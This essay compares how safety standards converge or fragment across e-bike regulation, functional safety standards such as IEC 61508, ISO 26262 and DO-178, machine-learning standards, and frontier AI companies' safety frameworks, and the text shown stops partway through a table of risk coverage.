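# Harmonisation and fragmentation of safety standards in engineering and frontier AI

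## What safety standards are and what it means for them to agree

A safety standard is a published document that sets requirements or test methods to keep a product or process from hurting people. Engineers use standards for lifts, car brakes, chemical plants and aircraft software. Many concern functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly when needed, for example to trigger an emergency shutdown. Several industries have derived their own functional safety standards from one general text, IEC 61508. Since September 2023, some companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have each published their own safety documents. In both fields, people disagree about how far the documents should match. Some of this disagreement is substantive, and some arises because people use the word "harmonisation" for several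 different things.

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a glossary that the two main international standards bodies publish jointly. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a page from the Croatian standards institute HZN, gives the definition as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A regulation provides binding legislative rules and is adopted by a public authority. Guide 2 leaves open whether anyone has to follow a standard. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a World Trade Organization treaty on product rules that obstruct trade, treats standards as voluntary and technical regulations as mandatory for its own purposes. In practice, a law, a contract or a buyer can make a voluntary standard binding.

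### The case of the electric bicycle

Electric bicycles run on lithium-ion batteries, which can catch fire if they are faulty. New York's fire department reported 666 battery fires between 2019 and 2023, with 28 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1271* (2024), a staff analysis of a bill on the subject. UL, an American organisation that writes safety standards and tests products against them, has a standard for the electrical systems of these bicycles, UL 2849, but it is not binding on its own.

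New York City Council's *Local Law 39* (2023) changed that in March 2023. It bans the sale, lease or rental of a powered bicycle unless an accredited laboratory has certified its electrical system to UL 2849, or to another standard that the city's consumer department has adopted by rule. The law is a regulation because the city imposes the obligation and the penalties, although UL's text still contains the technical requirements. There is no penalty for a first violation, but a repeat within two years can bring one of up to $1,000. The city has since gained the power to close shops that repeatedly break the law, as the NYC Mayor's Office announced.

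A contract can impose the same requirement on a seller. Newegg's online marketplace asks its sellers to document certification to the relevant consensus standards (*Micromobility Device Products Testing and Certification Information*). A seller shipping from a place with no e-bike law still has to provide the certificate to sell on Newegg.

Companies also make promises about themselves. In *New York City Law Mandates UL-Certification for Electric Bikes*, the e-bike retailer Upway assures customers that its own mechanics test every battery. Upway chooses the test and the testers and can change both whenever it likes. The AI companies' safety frameworks are similar in this respect, though they are far longer and concern much graver risks.

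### Who writes standards, and how

The three dominant international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards institutes. Europe also has regional bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Professional societies such as the engineers' association IEEE write standards, as do organisations like UL. Industry consortia also publish their own documents. In AI, these consortia include MLCommons, which builds benchmarks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. In *International standards and "private standards"* (2010), ISO accepts that privately written standards may be valid for their purpose but maintains that they lack the disciplines of formal standards. ISO has an obvious interest in this distinction,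 but it is real and concerns procedure.

In rough outline, the formal procedure starts with a committee of experts drafting a text. Interested parties comment, the committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies vote, with one vote per country. Consensus under the ISO/IEC rules "requires the resolution of substantial objections", which is much more than a majority and somewhat less than unanimity. ISO/IEC (1994) required approval from 75% of the national bodies casting a vote to publish drafts from the joint ISO/IEC committee on information technology, whose remit now includes AI. The trade agreement's code of good practice adds a comment period of at least 60 days, which a standards body may shorten for urgent safety problems.

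An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. They interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards. Several said that under the one-country-one-vote rule, a large technology company with offices in many countries can place its experts on several national committees at once. One interviewee compared people paid to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five. The case study was fairness in language models, where it is unusually hard to keep values out of the drafting, so the findings may not apply to a committee on pressure valves, for example.

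Roberts and Ziosi also explain why companies need outside pressure to adopt safety standards. Railway companies adopt a common gauge without much prompting because trains cannot run across a break in it. A safety standard mostly protects other people, so a company that ignores it may lose nothing. The pressure usually comes from a law that cites the standard, as in New York, or from a buyer large enough to dictate terms to its suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that pressure from buyers will work as well for AI, since one general-purpose model serves customers in every sector and few of them have that kind of leverage. Insurers could also apply pressure by refusing cover, or charging more for it, when a client cannot show compliance. ISO 17007, which gives guidance on drafting documents for use in compliance checks, includes insurers among its intended users, but that is weak evidence of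 how often they apply such pressure.

### Checking the product, and checking the checker

Conformity assessment is checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard, through testing, inspection or audit. The manufacturer, a customer or an independent laboratory can do it. Accreditation is a check on the laboratory, in which a separate body examines it and vouches for its competence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Micromobility Fire Safety Act* requires both. An e-bike's drive system must pass testing at a laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 or 17065, which are standards for laboratories and certifiers. The accrediting body must in turn belong to an international forum of such bodies.

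Even when a standard is agreed, firms can skip the testing or dispute which laboratories should do it. Adlin (2025) reports in *Amazon, UL Say Chinese Cos. Lied About E-Bike Safety Tests* that in December 2025 Amazon and UL accused a number of Chinese firms of advertising scooters and e-bikes as UL-certified when UL had never tested them. New York City had already chosen UL's standards as the default when its consumer department asked for views on which laboratories should count. The comments appear on the department's page for the rule, *Safety Standards for Powered Bicycles, PMDs and Batteries* (DCWP, 2023). One commenter worried about certificates from a laboratory accredited in North Korea. Others split along commercial lines. Two executives of Blaupunkt's American arm wanted only laboratories with United States federal recognition, while the bicycle maker Brompton wanted as many competent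 laboratories as possible, to avoid a shortage of legal bicycles.

### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A few companies began publishing such policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

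Around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments turned the practice into a pledge, which sixteen organisations signed. The signatories listed in AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Mistral AI in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China. Each promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they had chosen them, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below them. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy.

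The signatories agreed to have thresholds, but not on where to set them or what they should measure. A company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or some mixture of these. External checking is also optional, since a signatory must explain only how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its framework and its adherence to it. Such a framework is not a standard under the Guide 2 definition, because no recognised body has approved it and it does not rest on any consensus outside the company. Governments and companies could still build standards from these frameworks, and much of the argument is about whether they should.

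### Four degrees of agreement

Even by the official definition, harmonised standards can differ. Electropedia's *harmonized standards* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines them as standards from different bodies on the same subject that make products interchangeable or test results mutually intelligible. They may vary in presentation "and even in substance", for instance in their guidance on how to fulfil a requirement. EU law uses "harmonised standard" more narrowly, for a European standard that the Commission has requested and that companies can use to show compliance with EU legislation. In ordinary argument, people use the word even more loosely. ICC's *Harmonised AI standards to reduce fragmented global rules* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, praises standards as a common language for AI governance. It also recommends putting global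 standards ahead of national or regional ones, which is a very different aim because it calls for common rules.

It helps to separate four degrees.

**Shared vocabulary** is the least demanding form of agreement. Everyone uses the same words in the same sense, but their requirements can still contradict one another. The standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms. The Seoul text includes a definition of frontier AI that all the signatories accepted, but it does not define "severe risk".

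The next form of agreement is **shared tests**, where standards use the same test but set different requirements. Suppose two cities put e-bike batteries through the same heat test, but one requires them to survive a higher temperature. The rules differ, but anyone can see which is stricter and by how much. Electropedia (2013) calls such standards *comparable* and notes that they are not *harmonised*. Many people who call for harmonisation in AI would welcome even this much agreement.

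UL Solutions, UL's testing business, told California's legislators that the European battery standard EN 62133-2 has no environmental tests and far fewer electrical ones than UL 2271, its American counterpart. Passing the European standard is therefore little evidence that a battery would pass the American one. But a compliance director at the component maker SRAM, who had spent 14 years at UL, told New York that UL 2271 is very similar to a different European battery standard, EN 50604. How far apart Europe and America are therefore depends on which standards one compares. Two standards for the same risk are fragmented when their results can be neither compared nor substituted for each other, not merely when they differ in wording or strictness.

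**A common floor** is a minimum requirement that all must meet, though each may set stricter rules. American e-bike rules come close to one by accident. California's bill, as it stood in June 2024, accepted a laboratory test against either UL 2849 or the European e-bike standard EN 15194, while New York City named only the UL standard. A battery and drive system certified to UL 2849 could satisfy both, but a maker with only the European certificate could not sell in New York City. In AI, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed at Seoul to work towards shared risk thresholds, which could serve as a floor under the companies' own. A floor is hard to enforce without shared tests, though, because nobody can tell whether two companies have met the same requirement.

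**One text** means that everyone follows the same document. Illinois is moving towards this for e-bikes. It accepts either the UL or the European standard until the end of 2027 and only UL 2849 after that. A single text is simpler, but it imposes costs on anyone who built to the other one. A New York rental firm with 80 e-bikes complained to the city that even a Giant bicycle with an EN 15194 certificate had been ticketed, and that the firm was selling its fleet at a third of the price.

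### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, two authorities keep their own rules but agree to accept each other's approvals or test results, which brings much of the benefit of making the rules the same. The trade agreement gently pushes governments towards this. They must accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance, and the agreement encourages them to negotiate recognition agreements when another member asks. They need only give "positive consideration" to treating another country's regulations as equivalent.

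The Illinois arrangement is a one-sided version of mutual recognition, since the state temporarily accepts a European standard and gets nothing in return. Recognition depends on confidence that the other side's rule is adequate, and the parties in the e-bike case disagreed about that. UL Solutions pointed out that in January 2023 the European Commission had acted on a Dutch objection that EN 15194 was insufficient for safety. California's committee staff also had doubts about the European battery standard. Brompton pointed to the safety record of bicycles built to EN 15194. Neither company is neutral, since UL Solutions sells tests against the rival standard and Brompton sells bicycles. For AI, mutual recognition would mean something like governments accepting each other's evaluations of a model in place of their own, which would require them to trust each other's testers.

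Views differ on how much of this agreement is desirable or possible. Those who want safety standards brought together, including the International Chamber of Commerce, argue that divergent rules raise costs and close markets, and some add that gaps between the rules leave dangers unaddressed. Others would let standards differ, because industries and AI developers face different risks and a single standard adopted too early could commit everyone to the same mistakes. A third group thinks the choice is largely beyond the drafters' control, since rival states and rival firms have their own reasons to keep their standards different.

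## How functional safety came to have many standards

By the mid-1990s, the IEC was drafting one functional safety standard that any industry could use. Its drafters expected industries to write their own versions afterwards, so today's long list of standards is partly intentional. But aviation and machinery already had their own safety documents and kept them. Nearly all of these standards grade safety functions by how dependable they must be, but the grades are less comparable than they appear.

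### A general text and its descendants

Brazendale (1995) described the plan for the general standard, then a draft numbered IEC 1508, to provide a framework for standards in particular sectors, such as medicine, transport and process control. A group had recently started on the version for process control, which covers sites such as chemical plants and refineries, so the process industry was adapting the general standard before it was finished. Wilson and Black (1997), of Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the oil company BP, presented both drafts in one paper and described the process-control draft as an interpretation of the general one.

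The IEC published the first part of the standard, by then numbered IEC 61508, on 15 December 1998, and the other parts by 2000. In its catalogue, IEC (1998) justifies the single approach as a way to get a "rational and consistent technical policy" for all electrically based safety systems. Under the stated objectives of the second edition, IEC (2010), committees should use the text to write standards for their own sectors, and engineers should apply it directly where no such standard exists. The IEC also made it a basic safety publication, so other IEC committees have to take it into account. That status does not bind ISO or the organisations that write aviation standards.

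More standards followed over the next decade or so. IEC 61513 for the nuclear industry came out in 2001, IEC 61511 for process plants in 2003, and IEC 62061 for machinery in 2005. European rail engineers wrote EN 50126 on managing safety over a system's life, EN 50128 on software and EN 50129 on signalling. Carmakers used IEC 61508 itself until November 2011, when ISO published ISO 26262 for road vehicles. According to *Inadequate Risk Analysis Might Jeopardize The Functional Safety of Modern Systems* (2018), the sector committees kept some IEC 61508 concepts unchanged and reworked others to fit local practice.

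After that, each committee revised its text on its own schedule. The current process standard still consists mainly of parts from 2016, with one amendment from 2017 (IEC, 2026). IEC issued edition 2.2 of the machinery standard in March 2026 (IEC, 2026). The car standard, ISO 26262, reached its second edition in 2018. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, so it is older than any version of ISO 26262, which descends from it.

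### Standards with other ancestors

Aviation's document on software in aircraft systems, DO-178, is much older. The American body RTCA first issued it in the early 1980s, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12. *Knowledge and skills requirements for the software design and testing* (2019) explains that DO-178 is formally a guideline, but the authorities treat it as a de facto standard. The current revision is DO-178C, and a companion, DO-254, covers electronic hardware. Aviation may have influenced the other standards, since *Inadequate Risk Analysis* traces the established approaches to safety-critical software back to aerospace.

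Besides IEC 62061, machinery has ISO 13849, which descends from the 1996 European standard EN 954-1. EN 954-1 sorted control circuits into categories by their structure, such as a single channel or two channels that check each other. In 2006, ISO added failure rates and a scale of performance levels from PL a to PL e. An attempt to merge ISO 13849 with IEC 62061 failed, and a factory that installs a new press or robot can choose either standard for the same safety function.

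### Wear and mistakes

Ron Bell, a British safety engineer who chaired the IEC working group on functional safety, lists physical faults in a device as one source of control-system failure. For example, a relay wears out or a solder joint cracks. Engineers call this a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but manufacturers know roughly how often relays of that type fail, and engineers can use those figures to calculate a failure rate for a whole circuit. They can reduce this rate with better parts, duplicate channels and self-tests.

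A systematic failure comes from a human mistake in the specification, the design, the program or the maintenance instructions. Every copy of the product contains the mistake and fails whenever the triggering conditions occur. A second channel does not help if it runs the same faulty program. It is also impossible to calculate a meaningful rate for mistakes that nobody has found.

The standards therefore set numerical limits on random failures and try to prevent systematic failures by demanding more careful work for more critical functions. ISO 26262, for instance, has tables showing how strongly it recommends each software method for each grade. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reproduces one of these tables, on error handling. The only method highly recommended there for the second-highest grade is graceful degradation, in which a system drops less important functions when something goes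 wrong. For the highest grade, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended.

In *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système*, Quéré and Baufreton (2017) summarised years of comparison by a French working group with members from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Alstom. They pointed out that none of the standards' requirements directly measures how much software contributes to the safety of a system. An assessor can check whether someone reviewed the software requirements, or what share of the code the tests exercised. Such reviews and tests probably make software safer, but the standards do not measure by how much.

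### How each industry chooses a level

Under IEC 61508, a safety function's safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how much risk the function has to remove. The levels run from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Suppose a chemical reactor without protection would rupture once in 10 years, and the operator will tolerate one rupture in 20,000 years. The emergency shutdown may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times the plant needs it. This puts it in SIL 3, which covers the range from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 10,000. For functions that work continuously or very often, IEC 61508 uses dangerous failures per hour instead.

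ISO 26262 sets its grade, the ASIL, without such a calculation. Engineers score a hazard in a particular driving situation for severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well the driver could avoid harm). In Quéré and Baufreton's example, a car loses its headlights at night on a road without street lights, and controllability depends on whether the driver can still stop somewhere safe. Maximum scores on all three give ASIL D, the highest grade. Each step down on any score lowers the grade by one, through C and B to A, and below that ordinary quality management is enough.

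ISO 13849 uses similar questions for machinery. Engineers consider how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way.

In aviation, engineers start from the failure condition, meaning the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it. A catastrophic condition calls for development assurance level (DAL) A, and a failure with no effect on safety gets level E. Engineers do not score exposure separately. They must also show that a catastrophic condition will occur less than once in a billion flight hours on average, a rate far too low to confirm by testing.

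Quéré and Baufreton found further starting points in other sectors. Nuclear engineers begin with accident conditions for a type of reactor and the state of the plant. Rail engineers begin with a hazard and its potential to develop into an accident, and spacecraft engineers with the final consequences of a failure. *Towards a Cross-Domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems* (2021) compares software standards in seven industries and reaches much the same result. All of them use levels of criticality but define them differently.

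### One failure rate under four schemes

If a safety function's hardware fails dangerously 5 times in 100 million hours of operation, a single machine that runs day and night would have one such failure about every 2,300 years on average. A fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would average 20 a year.

| Scheme | Highest grade | Limit on random failures for that grade | Result for 5 failures in 100 million hours |
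|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (general) | SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | SIL 3 |
| ISO 13849 (machinery) | PL e | 1 in 10 million hours | PL e |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | ASIL D | 1 in 100 million hours | Misses ASIL D by a factor of 5 |
| Aviation | DAL A | 1 in 1 billion flight hours for a catastrophic condition | Misses by a factor of 50 |

The rail standard EN 50129 uses the same numerical bands as IEC 61508, so the function would be rated SIL 3 there too. It would be a mistake, for several reasons, to conclude from the table alone that a circuit good enough for the most dangerous machine in a factory is nowhere near good enough for an aircraft.

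The aviation target applies to the failure condition, not to any one circuit. An aircraft designer would probably install two or more of these circuits. If two of them failed independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour would be about 1 in 400 trillion, far below the limit. Real circuits share power supplies, wiring and software, so the true chance would be much higher. For this reason the aviation rules also set a minimum number of independent faults that must coincide before a serious condition can occur. Because this circuit misses the target by a factor of 50, it must not be the only thing preventing a catastrophe, but it may still have a place in an aircraft.

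The same circuit can also have a different failure rate under each standard. Unlike the IEC 61508 calculation, the car industry's ISO 26262 calculation includes certain faults that become dangerous only in combination with another fault. A failure rate of 5 in 100 million under IEC 61508 would therefore probably be higher under ISO 26262, and the circuit would miss ASIL D by more than a factor of 5.

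Engineers also disagree about which SIL corresponds to ASIL D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) matches the grades by approximate hourly failure rate, which puts ASIL D beside SIL 4. A common rule of thumb equates it with SIL 3, on the grounds that SIL 4 requires redundant hardware and ASIL D does not. ASIL D's target for the share of dangerous faults that self-tests catch, 99%, also fits SIL 3 better. ASIL B is even harder to place, because it matches SIL 3 by failure rate but SIL 2 by the share of faults caught, and some cautious analysts put it at SIL 1. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* also gives ASIL A a rate of about one failure in a million hours, but ISO 26262 sets no numerical hardware target for that grade.

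PL e and SIL 3 can be matched more reliably because both are machinery grades with the same band for random failures, but even this band covers only hardware.

Software standards are even harder to compare. In *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards*, Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues (2012) compared what the standards for civil aviation, cars, space, process automation, nuclear plants and rail require at their lowest and highest levels. They called the resulting equivalences tentative. Five years later, Quéré and Baufreton, from the same working group, were only a little more confident. They thought a qualitative comparison was feasible for the top levels of the automation, car, nuclear and rail standards, which mostly prescribe methods. They left open whether a quantified comparison was feasible and how DO-178 level A compares with the others.

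Their slides show why DO-178 differs from the other standards. It sets objectives and mostly lets developers choose how to reach them. At higher levels it adds objectives and activities, and calls for more independent checking. ISO 26262 requires the same documents from ASIL A to ASIL D but changes the methods. At its highest software level, the rail standard highly recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. DO-178 does not recommend them even at level A. A developer who has fully met one standard may therefore lack the evidence that another requires, although products built to either standard may be equally safe.

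### Why the industries went separate ways

The most obvious reason is that the hazards differ. A train that detects a fault can usually stop, and a process plant can often shut down, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. If a safe state exists, engineers can build a separate safety system just to reach it; otherwise, the control system itself has to keep working despite the fault. An engineering paper from FISITA, the international federation of automotive engineering societies, used this kind of difference to argue that road, rail and air transport may each need more detailed norms than a general text can provide.

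The standards also differ partly because industries buy and build things differently. A chemical plant is usually a one-off, and its operator can buy sensors and controllers that their makers have certified to IEC 61508 and combine them under IEC 61511. Carmakers build the same design hundreds of thousands of times, from parts that suppliers often develop before they know which vehicle the parts will go into. For such parts, ISO 26262 has the supplier write down its assumptions about the vehicle and the carmaker later check whether they hold. ISO 26262 also grades individual safety requirements, so one electronic controller can contain software of several grades, whereas the other software standards generally grade all the software in a controller together.

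Regulators also shape the standards. Aviation authorities approve a design before it enters service, and they are used to inspecting the evidence that DO-178 calls for. In rail, the safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, can serve as a legal document. Companies therefore find a sector standard that fits their regulator's procedure much more useful than a better standard that does not fit it.

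Different committees also write the standards. IEC subcommittee SC 65A is responsible for both IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, but a different IEC committee writes IEC 62061 and an ISO committee writes ISO 26262. Each committee has its own experts and its own users, who have already paid to comply with the existing text.

It is hard to say how much each reason contributes, but two cases suggest that differences in hazards explain only part of the split. The two machinery standards apply to the same machines in the same factories, so they must be separate mostly because of institutions and history. Hazards also don't easily explain the disagreement over formal methods, since a software error is hardly less dangerous in an airliner than in a railway signal. That disagreement seems to be more about whether a standard should prescribe methods at all.

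The French group's comparisons support a mixed explanation. *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (2019) recounts how Blanquart and colleagues gathered experts from six industries for a 2012 paper on safety levels. In a later summary, Quéré and Baufreton describe a very similar overall approach across industries. They attribute some of the differences to presentation, but others were substantive, including whether exposure counts and how far redundancy relaxes the requirements. The aviation and car standards give guidance on assigning each component a lower grade when a function is split between independent components. The rail and space standards offer no specific guidance on this, and the nuclear standards do not consider it. The group didn't expect companies to reuse whole systems across industries on a large scale, but it thought they could realistically share tools, such as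 those for safety analysis.

Other researchers were more critical. *Benchmark study on international functional safety standards*, from the French industrial-risk institute INERIS, reports that the standards use similar terms with different meanings and that some of their underlying assumptions are ambiguous or "scientifically questionable". EXCROSS, an EU project on certification in transport, compared the situation to the Tower of Babel and said that a common approach could improve safety and cut costs. The project was set up to promote cooperation between sectors, so it was likely to favour a common approach, but the confusion over terms is easy to confirm from the standards themselves.

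### The same pattern with machine learning

Functional safety assumes that danger comes from malfunctions in the control system, but a machine-learning system can be dangerous even when it works exactly as built. A car's camera and neural network may have no faults or coding errors and still miss a pedestrian in fog, because the training data contained too few foggy scenes. The methods that ISO 26262 recommends for software mostly assume that people write the program from a specification, which is why, as early as 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* examined how well they suited software trained on data.

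The car industry responded with a new standard alongside the old one. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, describes the standard's subject as risk from "functional insufficiencies", or gaps in a function's specification or performance. The pedestrian in the fog is an example. An annex to the standard discusses machine learning.

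UL had meanwhile taken a different approach in UL 4600, its standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The first edition appeared in April 2020 and the third in March 2023. Companies that follow the standard must assemble a safety case for the whole product, but they can largely choose their own technology and methods.

ISO then added ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus than a full international standard and can come out sooner. ISO/PAS 8800 covers functional insufficiencies as well as the random and systematic faults that ISO 26262 already covered. According to Simkin, the draft of ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving, had an annex on the safety and cybersecurity of AI. An engineer working on a self-driving car could therefore find relevant guidance in several ISO documents and one from UL.

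An attempt at a general text is also under way, as it was in the 1990s. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), published in January 2024, distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function protecting people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it describes risks and available methods without setting requirements.

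Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. According to the British standards institute BSI, the specification's scope includes the same three uses of AI and some general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. A joint group of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI and the IEC subcommittee behind IEC 61508 handles functional safety and AI, so the general work on AI at least has an institutional link to the older standard.

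The aviation industry is again writing its own standards. SAE International, an engineers' association, and EUROCAE work together through two committees, G-34 and WG-114. In 2021 they published a joint statement on why existing aviation standards do not fit machine learning. They also took on a process standard for developing and approving aircraft products that use machine learning, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Their joint work has at least avoided a split between America and Europe at the drafting stage.

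Cars got their own functional safety standard 13 years after the first part of the general standard, IEC 61508, appeared. For machine learning the order was reversed, and the car industry had its own specification while the general requirements were still in draft. Those requirements will have to fit around industry-specific documents that companies have already started to use, which probably makes a single framework less likely.

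Some engineers doubt that anyone should be writing these standards yet. Chambers (2025) argued in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list for system safety specialists, that standards for AI-driven guidance systems were fruitless because even the developers of such systems do not fully understand how they work. Chambers, who has 50 years of experience with safety-critical systems, thought the best way to achieve SIL 4 or ASIL D was to remove the AI altogether. He was replying to Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, shortly before the TS 22440 group was due to meet in Sydney. Kindermann accepted that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today might struggle to defend the choice after an accident, but he could imagine a time when an engineer would have to explain not using it.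 In the meantime, he wanted AI developers to adopt basic disciplines such as managing requirements and proving that a concept is valid.

One of the uses in TR 5469, in which a conventional safety function guards AI-controlled equipment, keeps AI out of the critical path, much as Chambers recommends. This works well for a robot arm, which a simple light barrier can stop when someone comes too near. It is much harder for a car in traffic, because the safety function would have to judge whether the road ahead is clear, which is the task engineers need the AI for.

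More documents are likely. Connected Automated Driving's *2025 Gaps and Recommendations* (2025) counted 341 published standards on connected and automated driving by March 2025, with 48 more in development. The total includes mapping, communications and privacy, so it greatly overstates the number that deal with safety. The report still found important gaps, and it criticised existing AI standards for mostly covering general principles and lacking guidance for the particular demands of automated vehicles. The same reasoning led industries to write their own versions of IEC 61508. The report also called for AI risk assessment to fit better with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and warned about regulatory fragmentation.

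IEC 61508 is about to enter its third edition. Voting on the final draft of the first part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC (2026) lists more detailed requirements on staff competence and new requirements on the independence of those who check safety work. The scope now includes a clarification on AI, but the requirements related to AI, human factors and security cover only hazard and risk analysis. For other aspects of these topics, the text refers readers to guidance elsewhere. In the software part, IEC has given data-driven systems a separate annex of guidance.

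## What the frontier AI frameworks share and where they differ

The functional safety standards contain no instructions for AI developers whose model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies that build such models rely on their own frontier safety frameworks instead. These frameworks follow much the same procedure, but they cover different dangers, set different thresholds and leave the final decision to different people. Several leading companies have also weakened their promises to stop if their safeguards are not ready.

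### The common procedure

A company first identifies a capability that could lead to severe harm and works out how it could do so. Most of the policies METR compared cover three such capabilities: helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Automated research is a concern partly because it could speed up the development of the other dangerous capabilities.

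The company then tests its models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, checked whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Testers have to bring out everything a model can do, which the policies call elicitation. A model that fails a task at first may succeed when it reasons step by step or when testers take the best of many answers, and a determined attacker would try both.

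Next, the company compares the results with its capability threshold and adds safeguards if the model has reached it. Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, restrict what users can do. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, hold it back or stop developing it.

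METR's edition of December 2025 compares twelve policies on nine elements of this procedure.

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
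| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six companies' policies have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon's lacks only conditions for halting development. Cohere's has just four and mostly covers more ordinary harms, such as discriminatory outputs and insecure code. METR's first edition, in August 2024, covered three policies and already described most of the same elements. Later companies probably borrowed from the early ones, and the Seoul pledge included several of the same elements.

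The counts show whether a policy contains an element, not how demanding that element is. All twelve policies count as including accountability because METR treats an intention to set up oversight as enough. Some companies have also rewritten their policies since the figures for halting were compiled.

### The same danger under different thresholds

If tests showed that a model could give a biology undergraduate a lot of help to make a known biological weapon, the model would have High capability under Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, because it would enable people with only a basic technical background to create a known threat. It would also reach the lower of the two weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) if the weapon could do catastrophic damage. Microsoft would rate the model High too, since its example of a medium-skilled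 actor is someone with a science or engineering education.

Google DeepMind instead considers, in Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, whether the model's help would add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Testers would therefore need some idea of how many people would try to make the weapon and how much damage they would do, which is hard to learn from testing a model. Meta considers whether the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, so help that people can easily get elsewhere counts for less.

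The baseline for judging how much danger a model adds matters more as AI improves. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic suggests judging this against the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a company from excusing a new model on the grounds that rivals already sell something just as dangerous, whereas Meta's wording arguably allows that excuse.

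The labels are no easier to compare than SIL and ASIL grades, because companies define "critical" differently. At OpenAI, Critical is the level above High and covers capabilities that could create a new kind of severe threat. Microsoft's Critical level includes models that make it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon, which is close to OpenAI's High. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Meta will stop developing a model at its critical level unless the model is made safer.

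xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores instead. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgment about "meaningful" help, but a score is only indirect evidence of whether someone could carry out an attack. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the understanding of these risks is still developing.

### Which risks count, and who decides

The three longest-established frameworks all cover biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research, but otherwise their coverage differs. The table uses the current Anthropic policy and the versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks that METR compared.

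| | Anthropic, Version 3.4 | OpenAI, Version 2 | Google DeepMind, Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes |

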